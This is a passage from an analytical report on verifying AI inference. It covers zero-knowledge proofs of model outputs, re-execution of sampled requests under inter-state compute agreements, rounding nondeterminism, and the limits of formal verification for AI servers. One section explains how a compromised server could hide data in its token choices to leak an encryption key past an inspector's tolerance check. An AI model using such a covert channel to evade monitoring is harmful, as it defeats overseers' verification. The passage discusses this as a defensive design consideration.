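where c is the published commitment. The proof is zero-knowledge, which means that it reveals nothing else about W.

Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it, as a single matrix multiplication shows. Suppose a provider claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. The usual way of multiplying them takes n³ multiplications of individual numbers. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers r and test whether

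A × (B × r) = C × r,

which takes only 3n². For n = 5,000, this is 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion. If any entry of C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, provided that nobody could predict r when choosing C.

FlashProve has a harder task, because the user doesn't have the weights and a model does much more than multiply matrices. But it also depends on unpredictable challenges. In an interactive protocol, the user would send these one at a time. FlashProve uses hash functions to turn such a protocol into a single proof that the provider can send all at once (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*).

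#### Overhead and restrictions

The main drawback is GPU time. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as answering the same requests with vLLM, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. A GPU would need three to four days to prove the answers it produced in one hour. Shi and colleagues argue that companies would reject GPU kernels that ran only three times slower, whatever security they offered.

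The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, although the text is only a few kilobytes. A user can check the proof without a GPU in about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. The provider needs about 39 minutes to prepare the commitment, which can then be used for roughly 16 million requests.

Users would normally read an answer before its proof arrived. Razzaq reports that proving a batch of 24 requests takes at least 221 seconds on one H100. At the speed given for a single request, proving 1,024 tokens takes about a minute. This delay matters little to a regulator who checks records later, but a program that would otherwise act on an answer immediately would have to wait for the proof.

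The limit of 1,024 tokens per request excludes long documents and most work by AI agents. The published results also cover only one model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. The prover's work depends on the smaller number, so a model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would take much more computation to prove.

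The 72-fold figure compares calculations in different number formats, since the prover used 4-bit weights and vLLM used 8-bit numbers. A provider would have to compute its answers with exactly the arithmetic that it proves. Otherwise, it might be unable to prove some answers that its server had produced honestly.

#### Why the server leaves the base for integrity

If a faulty driver corrupts a number in GPU memory and the server gives a wrong answer, the provider has practically no chance of constructing a valid proof for it, because the committed model did not produce it. The user's check fails, so the user knows not to rely on the answer. The same happens if the fault is in PyTorch, the Linux kernel or the GPU itself, or if somebody has deliberately substituted a cheaper model. These layers can still prevent the user from getting a proved answer, but they can no longer make a wrong one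 pass the check.

AI companies have their own reasons to want verifiable inference. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an overview from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, notes that it also helps developers guard against insiders who tamper with a deployed model.

The user must still trust the verification program, the computer that runs it and the security of the hash functions. The user must also know which model the commitment refers to. A provider could commit to a cheaper model from the start, and every proof would still be valid. To rule this out, someone must evaluate the committed model and publish the result together with its commitment.

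A proof also covers only the text the model received. When Claude Code deleted the model's earlier reasoning in 2026, users got poor answers that could still have come with valid proofs.

#### Why the server stays in the base for secrecy

To construct a proof, the provider's software needs the weights and the conversation unencrypted. A compromised driver could send both to an attacker while the GPU produced a valid proof. The zero-knowledge property only hides the weights from the person who receives the proof.

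FlashProve adds its prover to the trusted computing base for secrecy. The zero-knowledge guarantee holds only if the prover follows the protocol, including its use of random numbers. A faulty or malicious prover could leak information about the weights in the 18.78 MB it sends to users. The prover comes with no formal proof, according to Pogorelec, so people have to audit its code.

#### What the Lean proofs cover

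FlashProve's developers used Lean to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. Completeness means an honest provider can produce a proof that passes the check. Soundness means a dishonest provider has practically no chance of passing with a false claim.

Users can choose between two verification programs, a fast one in C++ and a slow one in Lean. A Lean proof shows that the Lean program accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The C++ program has no such proof, but the two agreed on every test. Users could sensibly run the C++ program for routine checks and the Lean program for disputes. Even the Lean program relies on Lean's unverified compiler and runtime.

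According to Pogorelec, Anthropic warns that the system's developers do not promise that its technical paper, Lean protocol and running code all match. Somebody has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code.

### Running a sample of the work again

A simpler way to check an answer is to compute it again on another machine. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes such a system for an agreement between rival states. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and presents the system as a working draft that still needs testing.

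Simple devices on a data centre's network links compute hashes, or short fingerprints, of all traffic that enters or leaves the servers. An outside inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspector chooses some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to an isolated room inside the data centre. If the operator changed the data, the hashes would no longer match.

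The room contains a fast GPU machine and a small comparator. Of the two, the inspector has to trust only the comparator. The comparator gives the GPU machine the model and the question, then compares the result with the answer that the operator recorded. It withholds the recorded answer from the GPU machine because an attacker who controlled that machine could otherwise return the answer without running the model.

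The comparator can be very small because it only checks signatures, manages inputs and compares bits. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, an earlier prototype that checks an untrusted processor's results with 3,543 lines of hardware design code, and considers that small enough to verify formally. A full AI server has thousands of times as much code.

The comparison cannot detect a fault that both machines share. For example, if Anthropic had rerun the calculations affected by the XLA compiler's top-k fault using the same compiler and batch sizes, both runs would probably have produced the same wrong tokens. Cankaya therefore wants at least three sets of comparison equipment with different hardware, software and suppliers. A layer leaves the trusted computing base only if the second run doesn't depend on the same version of it.

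Like FlashProve's prover, the isolated room enlarges the trusted computing base for secrecy, because it needs the unencrypted weights and conversations. The inspector also controls some of the equipment inside. Cankaya accepts practically no leakage to the inspector, so the room needs guards, one-way data links and close monitoring of every cable.

### When two correct machines disagree

Two machines can give different answers without any fault, because computers round numbers during addition. In the common 16-bit format, numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are 2 apart, and the usual rounding rule turns 2,049 into 2,048. Therefore

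(2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048

2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,050.

A GPU adds thousands of products to compute each result, in an order that depends on the type of GPU, the libraries, how the model is split among GPUs and the number of requests in the batch. The same question can therefore produce slightly different probabilities when the server is busy.

These differences are usually harmless, but they can change an answer if two tokens are almost equally probable. Suppose one run gives "large" a probability of 0.3001 and "big" 0.3000, while another run reverses them. A server that always picks the most probable token will then choose different words, and the rest of the text may differ too. An inspector who compared only the finished texts would often accuse an honest operator.

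#### Allowing small differences

An inspector can avoid many false alarms by giving the model the recorded answer and checking whether each token was plausible at its position. This is also faster than generating the answer again, because the model can process all the recorded tokens together. *TOPLOC* describes a related method, in which the server records small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations as it generates the answer. Other providers can use the fingerprints to detect a changed model or prompt with a fraction of the original computation.

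However, any tolerance lets a compromised server hide information in its choice of tokens. If two tokens are acceptable at 1% of positions, the server can hide about 10 bits in every 1,000 tokens. At that rate, it could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about 26,000 tokens without failing the check. The weights of a large model would take far longer, because they contain trillions of bits.

#### Reproducing the rounding exactly

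Cankaya prefers to reproduce the original calculation bit for bit. The operator must record the GPU type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model is divided among GPUs, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while a model is in service, so the operator logs only one extra number per step. The operator must also avoid GPU kernels in which the order of additions depends on which thread finishes first.

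With this information, a program can imitate the GPU's rounding on a different kind of processor. The second run then no longer needs the same GPU, driver or CUDA libraries, which solves much of the problem of shared faults. Cankaya has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a fairly small model, but has not optimised the program for speed. An inspector currently has to choose between a fast second run on the same type of GPU, which may repeat the same faults, and a slower but more independent one.

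Rounding also complicates cryptographic proofs, which work with whole numbers. Cankaya lists reproducing a GPU's exact rounding inside a zero-knowledge proof as an open problem.

An exact comparison would still sometimes fail by accident, for example when a stray particle flips a bit in memory. A mismatch alone doesn't show whether the cause was a bit flip, a software error or cheating. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches. Otherwise, a cheating operator could blame every mismatch on the equipment, or an inspector could treat an ordinary fault as a violation.

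### The cost objection and sampling

Rerunning every request would roughly double the GPU cost, not counting the isolated room and its guards. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a verification system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Proving an answer with FlashProve takes 72 times the ordinary GPU time, so a provider could prove only one request in 720 for a 10% increase in GPU cost, or one in 7,200 for 1%.

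Random samples can still give strong evidence about the whole service. If a share p of all answers is wrong and an inspector checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one wrong answer is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is 95%. An inspector who finds no errors in 3,000 checks can be fairly confident that fewer than one answer in a thousand is wrong. The required number of checks does not depend on how many answers the service gives, so larger services need a smaller share of their answers checked. One H100 could produce 3,000 proofs in less than eight hours at FlashProve's speed of about 9 seconds per request in a batch.

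Cankaya worked through an example with zkLLM, an older proof system that takes 803 seconds on one GPU to prove one request to a 13-billion-parameter model. In the example, a company with 200,000 GPUs answers about 17 billion requests a day and uses 100 more GPUs to prove about 11,000 of them. If all the proofs pass, the inspector can conclude with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the answers were wrong. With FlashProve, two H100s could produce as many proofs, although FlashProve was measured on requests only half as long as those used to measure zkLLM.

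That result would help enforce an agreement against widespread cheating, but it gives an individual user little protection. The remaining 0.028% could include 4.8 million wrong answers a day. An attacker who altered one chosen answer would have about a 1 in 1.6 million chance of being caught. Sampling therefore removes layers from the trusted computing base only for guarantees about the service as a whole.

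A provider could give individual users more assurance by letting them request a proof of any answer that matters to them. FlashProve constructs its proofs after the server has answered, so this would be possible if the provider kept the necessary records. The provider would do the heavy computation only for those answers, and users could treat a refusal to supply a proof as a warning.

The table compares the methods. "Server software" means every program on the provider's machine, from the gateway to the GPU's firmware.

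| Property | Method | Layers removed | Layers left | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of one user's data from other users | GIFT | Gateway, serving engine, Python packages and most of the framework | Monitor and its rules, GPU kernels, CUDA runtime, driver, GPU, host operating system, hypervisor, user's device | Up to 4.1% of throughput |
| Secrecy of users' data from the server's operator as well | GIFT-CC | The same layers, plus orchestration, the host operating system and the hypervisor | Monitor and its rules, GPU kernels, small Linux, CUDA runtime, driver, GPU, enclave hardware, user's device | Up to 10.7% of throughput |
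| Integrity of each proved answer | FlashProve | All server software and the chips that run it | Verification program, the computer that runs it, hash functions, evidence about the committed model | 72 to 94 times the ordinary GPU time |
| Integrity of the service as a whole | Re-execution of a random sample | Server software and chips, except those whose faults the second run shares | Comparator, network devices, physical security, any shared software or hardware | Depends on the sample; Cankaya's target is below 10%, ideally below 1% |

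## Expert judgement on what can and cannot be verified

GIFT leaves the GPU driver in the trusted computing base, and FlashProve leaves a verification program there. Unless someone proves such software correct, its users must rely on it without a proof. Most specialists regard formal proof as the strongest assurance available, but they disagree about how much real software it can cover and how soon.

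### Surveys of specialists

In June 2026, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving asked formal-methods specialists for two ratings common in surveys of research priorities, importance (how much good success would do) and tractability (how easily further work could achieve it). The aim, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), was to determine whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs.

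The two ratings can easily diverge. A proof of the whole Linux kernel would be extremely valuable and extremely hard, whereas a proof of one more hash function would be fairly easy and add little. *Expert Survey* (2025), in which 53 experts rated research areas in AI reliability and security, combined the ratings into a single score:

promise = importance × tractability.

Multiplying importance by tractability gives a maximum score of 25. Monitoring of AI agents, for example, averaged 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, which gives 19.7. An area rated 5 for importance and 2 for tractability would score 10. If AI made the work easier and raised its tractability to 4, the score would double.

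These experts preferred practical evaluation and monitoring to theoretical work. Six of their ten most promising areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities. They gave their ratings before AI agents wrote the long proofs of 2026, so the survey is weak evidence of how tractable verification is now. Some scores also depend on very few answers. Tests of AI's cyber capabilities scored 19.1, but only four people rated them. If one of the four had rated their importance a point higher, the score would have been 20.2, level with an area that ranked above them.

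A more recent agenda, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that AI coding agents could make proofs affordable for many infrastructure components, and that a proof removes a whole class of vulnerabilities. It accepts that verification cannot eliminate every risk. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), written by an expert committee, is similarly favourable and calls formal methods the "gold standard" for high assurance. Neither judgement shows that specialists expect anyone to verify a whole AI server.

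### Irving's forecast for 2027

Irving, who co-wrote the June 2026 survey, has made the much bolder prediction that compilers, the Linux kernel and major chips will be formally verified by 2027, though he adds a caveat about specifications written by AI.

The caveat matters because specifications are long. The definitions behind the xv6 theorem take 4,627 lines for a program of 6,657 lines. At the same ratio, a specification for a cut-down Linux of 1 million lines would take about 700,000 lines. A person reading 1,000 lines a day would need nearly three working years to read it. If AI wrote both the specification and the proof, people might never notice an error in the specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich nearly missed such an error in a far shorter text, when their theorem about power failures turned out to be worthless.

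As of early December 2026, the forecast is closest to coming true for compilers. CompCert and CakeML already have correctness proofs, but GCC, LLVM, XLA and NVIDIA's PTX translator don't. Proofs about compiled programs have also made verified compilers less necessary.

Linux is much further from verification. Claude has proved that the kernel's zlib code follows its standard, but nobody has verified the parts that manage memory, files and processes. Anyone attempting this would first have to deal with flaws like the 948 that OpenAI's system confirmed in a single run.

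Chip designers routinely prove parts of their circuits correct, but no major server processor or GPU has a proof that covers the whole chip. In one project published in 2023, engineers used a seven-and-a-half-hour computer search to prove that a circuit for dividing 64-bit numbers was correct. The company Harmonic has announced that its AI agent, Aristotle, can verify both software and hardware, according to Alcides Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend*. Most of the design of Hickey's small chip was never checked by proof, and he does not claim that other researchers could repeat his results.

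If "by 2027" means before the year begins, the forecast has less than four weeks left and will almost certainly fail for Linux and major chips. If it includes 2027, nearly 13 months remain. AI-written proofs have grown so quickly that someone could conceivably prove selected properties of a cut-down Linux in that time. Proving functional correctness for the whole kernel still looks unlikely.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

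Much of the debate about formal verification and AI goes beyond software. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proofs could counteract most of the catastrophic risks people associate with AI. One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to make it, spreads it with drones and floods social media with propaganda. They claim that provably safe infrastructure could stop such an attack at every stage. For instance, a DNA synthesiser could refuse any order that lacks a proof that the product is harmless.

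This plan needs a very reliable trusted computing base. An attacker who took over the synthesiser's operating system could skip the check, so the plan's safety would depend on a kind of software that almost nobody has verified.

Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs about the physical world will, at best, cover rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods. Drones, for example, do not come with proofs that they cannot crash or cause harm. Dickson reasons that such proofs would be worth a great deal of money, so several examples should come to mind if they were remotely practical.

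One reply called Dickson's argument a straw man. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues that Dickson examines, asks for proofs about a mathematical model of the world, which is a weaker demand than proofs about the world itself. But that difference doesn't fully answer Dickson, because a proof about a poor model gives little protection.

Another reply to Dickson's post pointed to the rapid progress of AI theorem provers. Lean's mathematics library already contained most of an undergraduate curriculum, and many AI systems were training on it. The best open-source prover at the time was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. The reply was right about the trend, as AI agents have since written proofs millions of lines long about real programs. A lack of past examples is therefore a poor guide to what is practical now.

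Dickson's argument is weaker still for server software, because verified software is already in use. Amazon runs the Nitro Isolation Engine in its commercial cloud, and Firefox uses verified cryptographic routines. A program handles bits, which a mathematical model can describe exactly. Dickson's objection applies mainly to the physical chips and to whatever the AI model's output causes people or machines to do.

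A proof about the server does not extend to those consequences. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by FAR.AI, gives the example of an AI tool that only answers questions. A user can turn it into an agent with a simple loop that asks for the best next action and carries it out automatically. A guarantee about the tool would not cover the agent. The speaker still considers verification an important part of a larger portfolio and objects mainly to overclaiming.

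### Closed source

NVIDIA keeps most of the source code for the CUDA runtime, its libraries and the GPU's firmware closed, so outsiders cannot prove that this code is correct. NVIDIA can read all of it, and already writes some security firmware in SPARK, so it has engineers who know how to verify software.

Even when software can be verified, its vendor may have little reason to do the work. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* argues that the makers of some common closed-source products, such as industrial control systems and the software of small banks and hospitals, lack proper incentives to secure them. NVIDIA's largest customers are much more powerful than a small hospital and could ask for proofs in their contracts, but many depend on CUDA, which weakens their bargaining position.

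Outsiders can also analyse the compiled program. According to Leip, one advantage is that a single processor model covers programs from many languages and compilers, including handwritten machine code. Customers also receive closed software in compiled form, so a proof would apply to the exact bytes on their servers.

Proving a closed binary correct is still much harder than proving an open one. Function names and comments are usually missing, so engineers must work out what each part is for before they can state what it should do. A licence may forbid this analysis. For GPU kernels, NVIDIA documents PTX but publishes no complete definition of the instructions the GPU executes. Outsiders would have to reconstruct those as well, and a new GPU generation could change them.

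A vendor could avoid most of these difficulties by writing the proof itself. It could publish the theorem and a fingerprint of the binary, then let an independent inspector run the proof checker at the vendor's site. Customers would have to trust the inspector but would not need to see the code. Amazon's plan to let third parties inspect the Nitro Isolation Engine is similar.

### Missing specifications

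Nobody has written down precisely what PyTorch or Kubernetes should do in every case. Mike Dodds describes the general problem in *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay for the formal-methods company Galois. He distinguishes difficult problems from those that only need more resources. More computing power can make a long proof feasible, but people would still have to decide how Kubernetes should behave when two administrators give it conflicting instructions.

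Even the programming language may lack a specification. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reports that researchers in the 1990s tried to describe COBOL, a language still common in banks and government, and admitted that their work applied to only 40% of it. Python's standard interpreter has the same problem.

#### Narrow properties

Some useful properties need very little specification. For memory safety, it is enough to say that whenever a program reads or writes address a at time t,

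a ∈ allocated(t),

where allocated(t) is the memory that the program may use at that moment. (A full definition also covers which object each pointer belongs to.) An engineer can write this once and apply it to any C program without knowing what the program is for. The essay on cyber resilience attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to memory errors, which would make this one property very valuable. The share is probably much lower for a program like vLLM, because ordinary Python code cannot make most of these errors.

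Memory-safe software can also have many serious faults. When Shi and colleagues replaced vLLM's block-lookup function, one user received another user's reply without any invalid memory access. *Formal Methods for Security*, an older workshop report, includes the question of how researchers should divide their effort between generic memory errors and mistakes in what a program computes. A proof of memory safety would do more for the GPU driver, which is written mostly in C, than for the serving engine.

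#### Unwritten rules

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) examines logic bugs, which memory safety does not prevent. A logic bug is behaviour that conflicts with a program's implicit rules, such as a rule that one customer never sees another's files. To find bugs, automated tools need an oracle, which is some way to recognise that a run has gone wrong. The simplest oracle is a crash, but a program normally doesn't crash when it breaks an implicit rule, so these tools rarely detect logic bugs.

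Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best. This is encouraging for verification because a model that recognises a broken rule must in some sense have worked out the rule. Engineers could ask it to write down the rules it finds in vLLM, correct the list and then try to prove each one. But the study doesn't show how many rules the models would miss. That matters because a complete specification needs every rule, while a model can find a bug by guessing just one correctly.

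Another option is to use an existing program as the specification. Alcides Fonseca reports that Harmonic's Aristotle fixed bugs in a C library for calculations with very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. The theorem has the form

for every input x, fast(x) = original(x).

One way to verify optimized code is to prove that it gives the same results as the simpler code it replaces, which avoids the need for a separate specification of what the library should do. GPU kernels are good candidates for this method because each fast kernel normally replaces a simple PyTorch operation, although the proof must allow for rounding differences. Any fault in the original remains, because the fast version has to match it.

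In the Keystone project, researchers in London and Lausanne aim to write specifications and proofs for a serving engine directly. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the goal as software for serving language models with strong, machine-checked guarantees. Its author is particularly worried about attacks that make the service unavailable and failures to separate customers who share a GPU. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds the project on the principle that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". That principle holds for proofs, which a checker can test, but not for specifications, so Keystone's researchers will still have to decide for themselves what separation between customers means.

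People also make mistakes when they write specifications. The essay on cyber resilience cites a 2024 study that found ten specification bugs in real software libraries, including an Amazon encryption library. Tolmach and Klaus suggest using a formal model as a reference for tests before a proof is complete. If the model and the program give different outputs for the same input, one of them is wrong, and engineers can find out which before they write a long proof based on a bad specification.

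A good specification is worth this effort because nobody has to predict the attack. *Subversion Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* makes this case for systems that may one day face opponents more capable than their designers. A proof that no request can ever read another's blocks also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

### Concurrency

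When several threads run at once, the number of possible orders of their steps grows extremely fast. If k threads each take m steps, there are

(k × m)! / (m!)^k

possible orders. Two threads with three steps each have 20. Eight threads with three steps each have about 370 quadrillion, and a real program has far more steps. Testing can therefore cover only a minute share of them.

The essay on cyber resilience describes concurrency as a conceptual problem because specialists lack frameworks even for reasoning about the properties they would want to prove. It gives the unverified multicore version of seL4 as an example and argues that AI is unlikely to help much. The xv6 theorem is strong evidence against this pessimism, because it covers eight threads and AI agents wrote its proof.

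The remaining difficulty is with programs not designed for such proofs. The method used for xv6 needs a clear rule about which thread owns each piece of memory. Programmers of a large serving engine may never have set such rules, or may break them to gain speed. GPU kernels have thousands of threads, but these usually run the same code on different parts of the data, which makes ownership easier to describe. TensorLean's proofs that some GPU kernels have no data races support this view.

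### Floating-point arithmetic

Mathematicians usually reason about exact numbers, but GPUs round after almost every operation. A proof that treats a model's weights and results as exact can therefore be valid and still not describe what the server computes. Requiring GPU kernels to return the exact answer would not solve this, because every practical kernel would fail.

A specification can instead limit the error. A GPU calculates an entry of a matrix product by adding n products aᵢ × bᵢ. If every step rounds to the nearest available number, and no number is too large or too small for the format, then

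|computed − exact| ≤ n × u × Σ|aᵢ × bᵢ|,

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. This holds for any order of additions, so the GPU can choose a different order when the server is busy without violating the specification.

Whether the limit is useful depends on the number format. For n = 5,120 and 32-bit numbers, u is 2^−24 and n × u is about 0.0003, so the error is small compared with the numbers being added. With the common 16-bit format, u is 2^−11 and n × u is 2.5, so the formula allows an error larger than the result. GPU kernels therefore often multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits.

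Proved limits on rounding error are much less useful for a whole model. If each of 80 layers could, at worst, double the error from the previous one, the proved limit would grow by a factor of 2^80, or about 10^24, although real rounding errors tend to cancel and stay small. That limit would be too loose to establish which token the model picks.

Engineers can avoid this by also specifying the order of operations, so that only one result is correct to the last bit. Cankaya proposes the same requirement for rerunning calculations. Floating-point arithmetic therefore seriously complicates specifications, but it is probably not a fundamental barrier to proofs.

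### Software that changes every day

*Formal Methods for Security* called the effort of keeping proofs up to date with changing programs a never-ending source of challenges. It recommended dividing proofs into modules and storing finished parts for reuse. If a change to a 200-module program affects one module and three others that depend on its interface, a tool needs to recheck only those four.

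This works only if the interfaces stay stable. A change to a central interface could invalidate most of the 200 module proofs, and large projects make such changes regularly.

Operators can also change their software less often. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built facilities that protect models against the most capable state attackers. They would run fixed software with as few features as possible, limit outside connections and use data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. The design reserves formal methods for the components that need the highest assurance. Because the software would rarely change, a proof could remain valid for months.

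However, customers would wait longer for new features, and flaws found in the unproved parts would remain until the next release. Few commercial services would accept these delays on all their servers. Accepting them is more realistic for a small number of machines that hold especially valuable weights.

The usual alternative to proof, finding and fixing bugs one by one, also has to keep up with change. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois finds this alarming, because defenders must find every bug while an attacker needs only one. If a program has 1,000 flaws and defenders find each with a probability of 99%, the chance that none remains is

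0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004,

and about ten flaws will normally be left.

The calculation is somewhat too pessimistic because it treats every flaw as equally useful to an attacker, when most attacks on a well-designed server need several flaws in a row. Galois also sells formal-methods work, so it benefits from this argument. Its recommendation is more moderate than the title. The company calls for proofs for critical components such as memory isolation and access control, and it acknowledges that existing tools are fragmented and hard to deploy.

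### Physical faults

Every proof about software assumes that the chip behaves as its mathematical model says. If the theorem is valid and its specification is right, a wrong result can occur only when an assumption is false, so

P(wrong result) ≤ P(some assumption is false).

The proof does nothing to reduce the probability on the right. Rowhammer attacks raise it deliberately.

Omohundro sees Rowhammer as a reason to use more formal methods. Designers have responded to each new version of the attack with another partial defence, and he thinks the attackers are winning. His ideal solution is to design chips that provably implement the digital model that software relies on. That would require a formal model of the electrical behaviour of memory cells, including how activity in one row disturbs its neighbours.

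Omohundro acknowledges that many bad memory chips are already in use. For these, he wants a provable description of every pattern of memory access that can cause errors. A memory controller could then block the dangerous patterns, or an operator could refuse to run programs that produce them.

Both ideas depend on how well the electrical model matches real chips. Cells on the same chip differ slightly, they age, and temperature affects them. A model with generous safety margins might cover these differences, but engineers would have to confirm the margins by measurement, which no proof can replace. Dickson's objection about the physical world is strongest here. Operators can still reduce the risk by using error correction and comparing results from separate machines.

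### Verified software that few people use

Solving all these technical problems wouldn't ensure that anyone used the results. The essay on cyber resilience gives several examples. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified program for encrypted connections, but most developers still use OpenSSL. CompCert is used in a few safety-critical applications and isn't an option in one of the most popular surveys of developers. seL4 also seems to be used only in a few safety-critical products.

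Verified code can be hard to adopt because it is incompatible with existing applications. The functions that applications call in miTLS are very different from those in OpenSSL, so developers would have to rewrite their applications to switch. Verified code may also run more slowly, need a different compiler or lack support for some machines. Developers who have never worked with proofs may be reluctant to maintain code that they cannot safely modify.

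Even style can be an obstacle to adopting verified code. Tools that generate such code often choose variable names and layouts that nobody on the receiving team would use, which complicated Firefox's adoption of HACL*. Mozilla adopted it anyway, helped by the fact that its routines are small and do the same job as the code they replace. The Nitro Isolation Engine succeeded because Amazon controls the hardware, the hypervisor and the decision to deploy it.

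Verification can also make software faster. Amazon's engineers found that fixing bugs discovered during verification often improved speed, and that a proof gave them the confidence to try optimisations they would otherwise have thought too risky. That could appeal to AI companies, which constantly rewrite GPU kernels to save computing time.

A further problem with open-source software is that whoever pays for a proof receives only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a proof of a library used by 1,000 companies costs $10 million and saves each company $50,000. The total saving is $50 million, but no single company would gain by paying for the proof alone. This applies to some extent to vLLM and PyTorch, although their largest users are big enough that one of them might find the work worthwhile. Public funders such as ARIA can pay when no company will.

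AI should reduce several of these obstacles. It can adapt verified code to an existing interface, repair proofs after a change and make the code faster. Hickey goes further and argues that verification has become essential to productivity, because people can't otherwise trust so much AI-generated code. His own measurements of the extra cost of verification varied too much to support a general economic claim. His argument is most plausible for new software. Operators of existing systems, especially in critical infrastructure, are often slow to install even urgent security fixes, and replacing software with a verified version is a much larger change.
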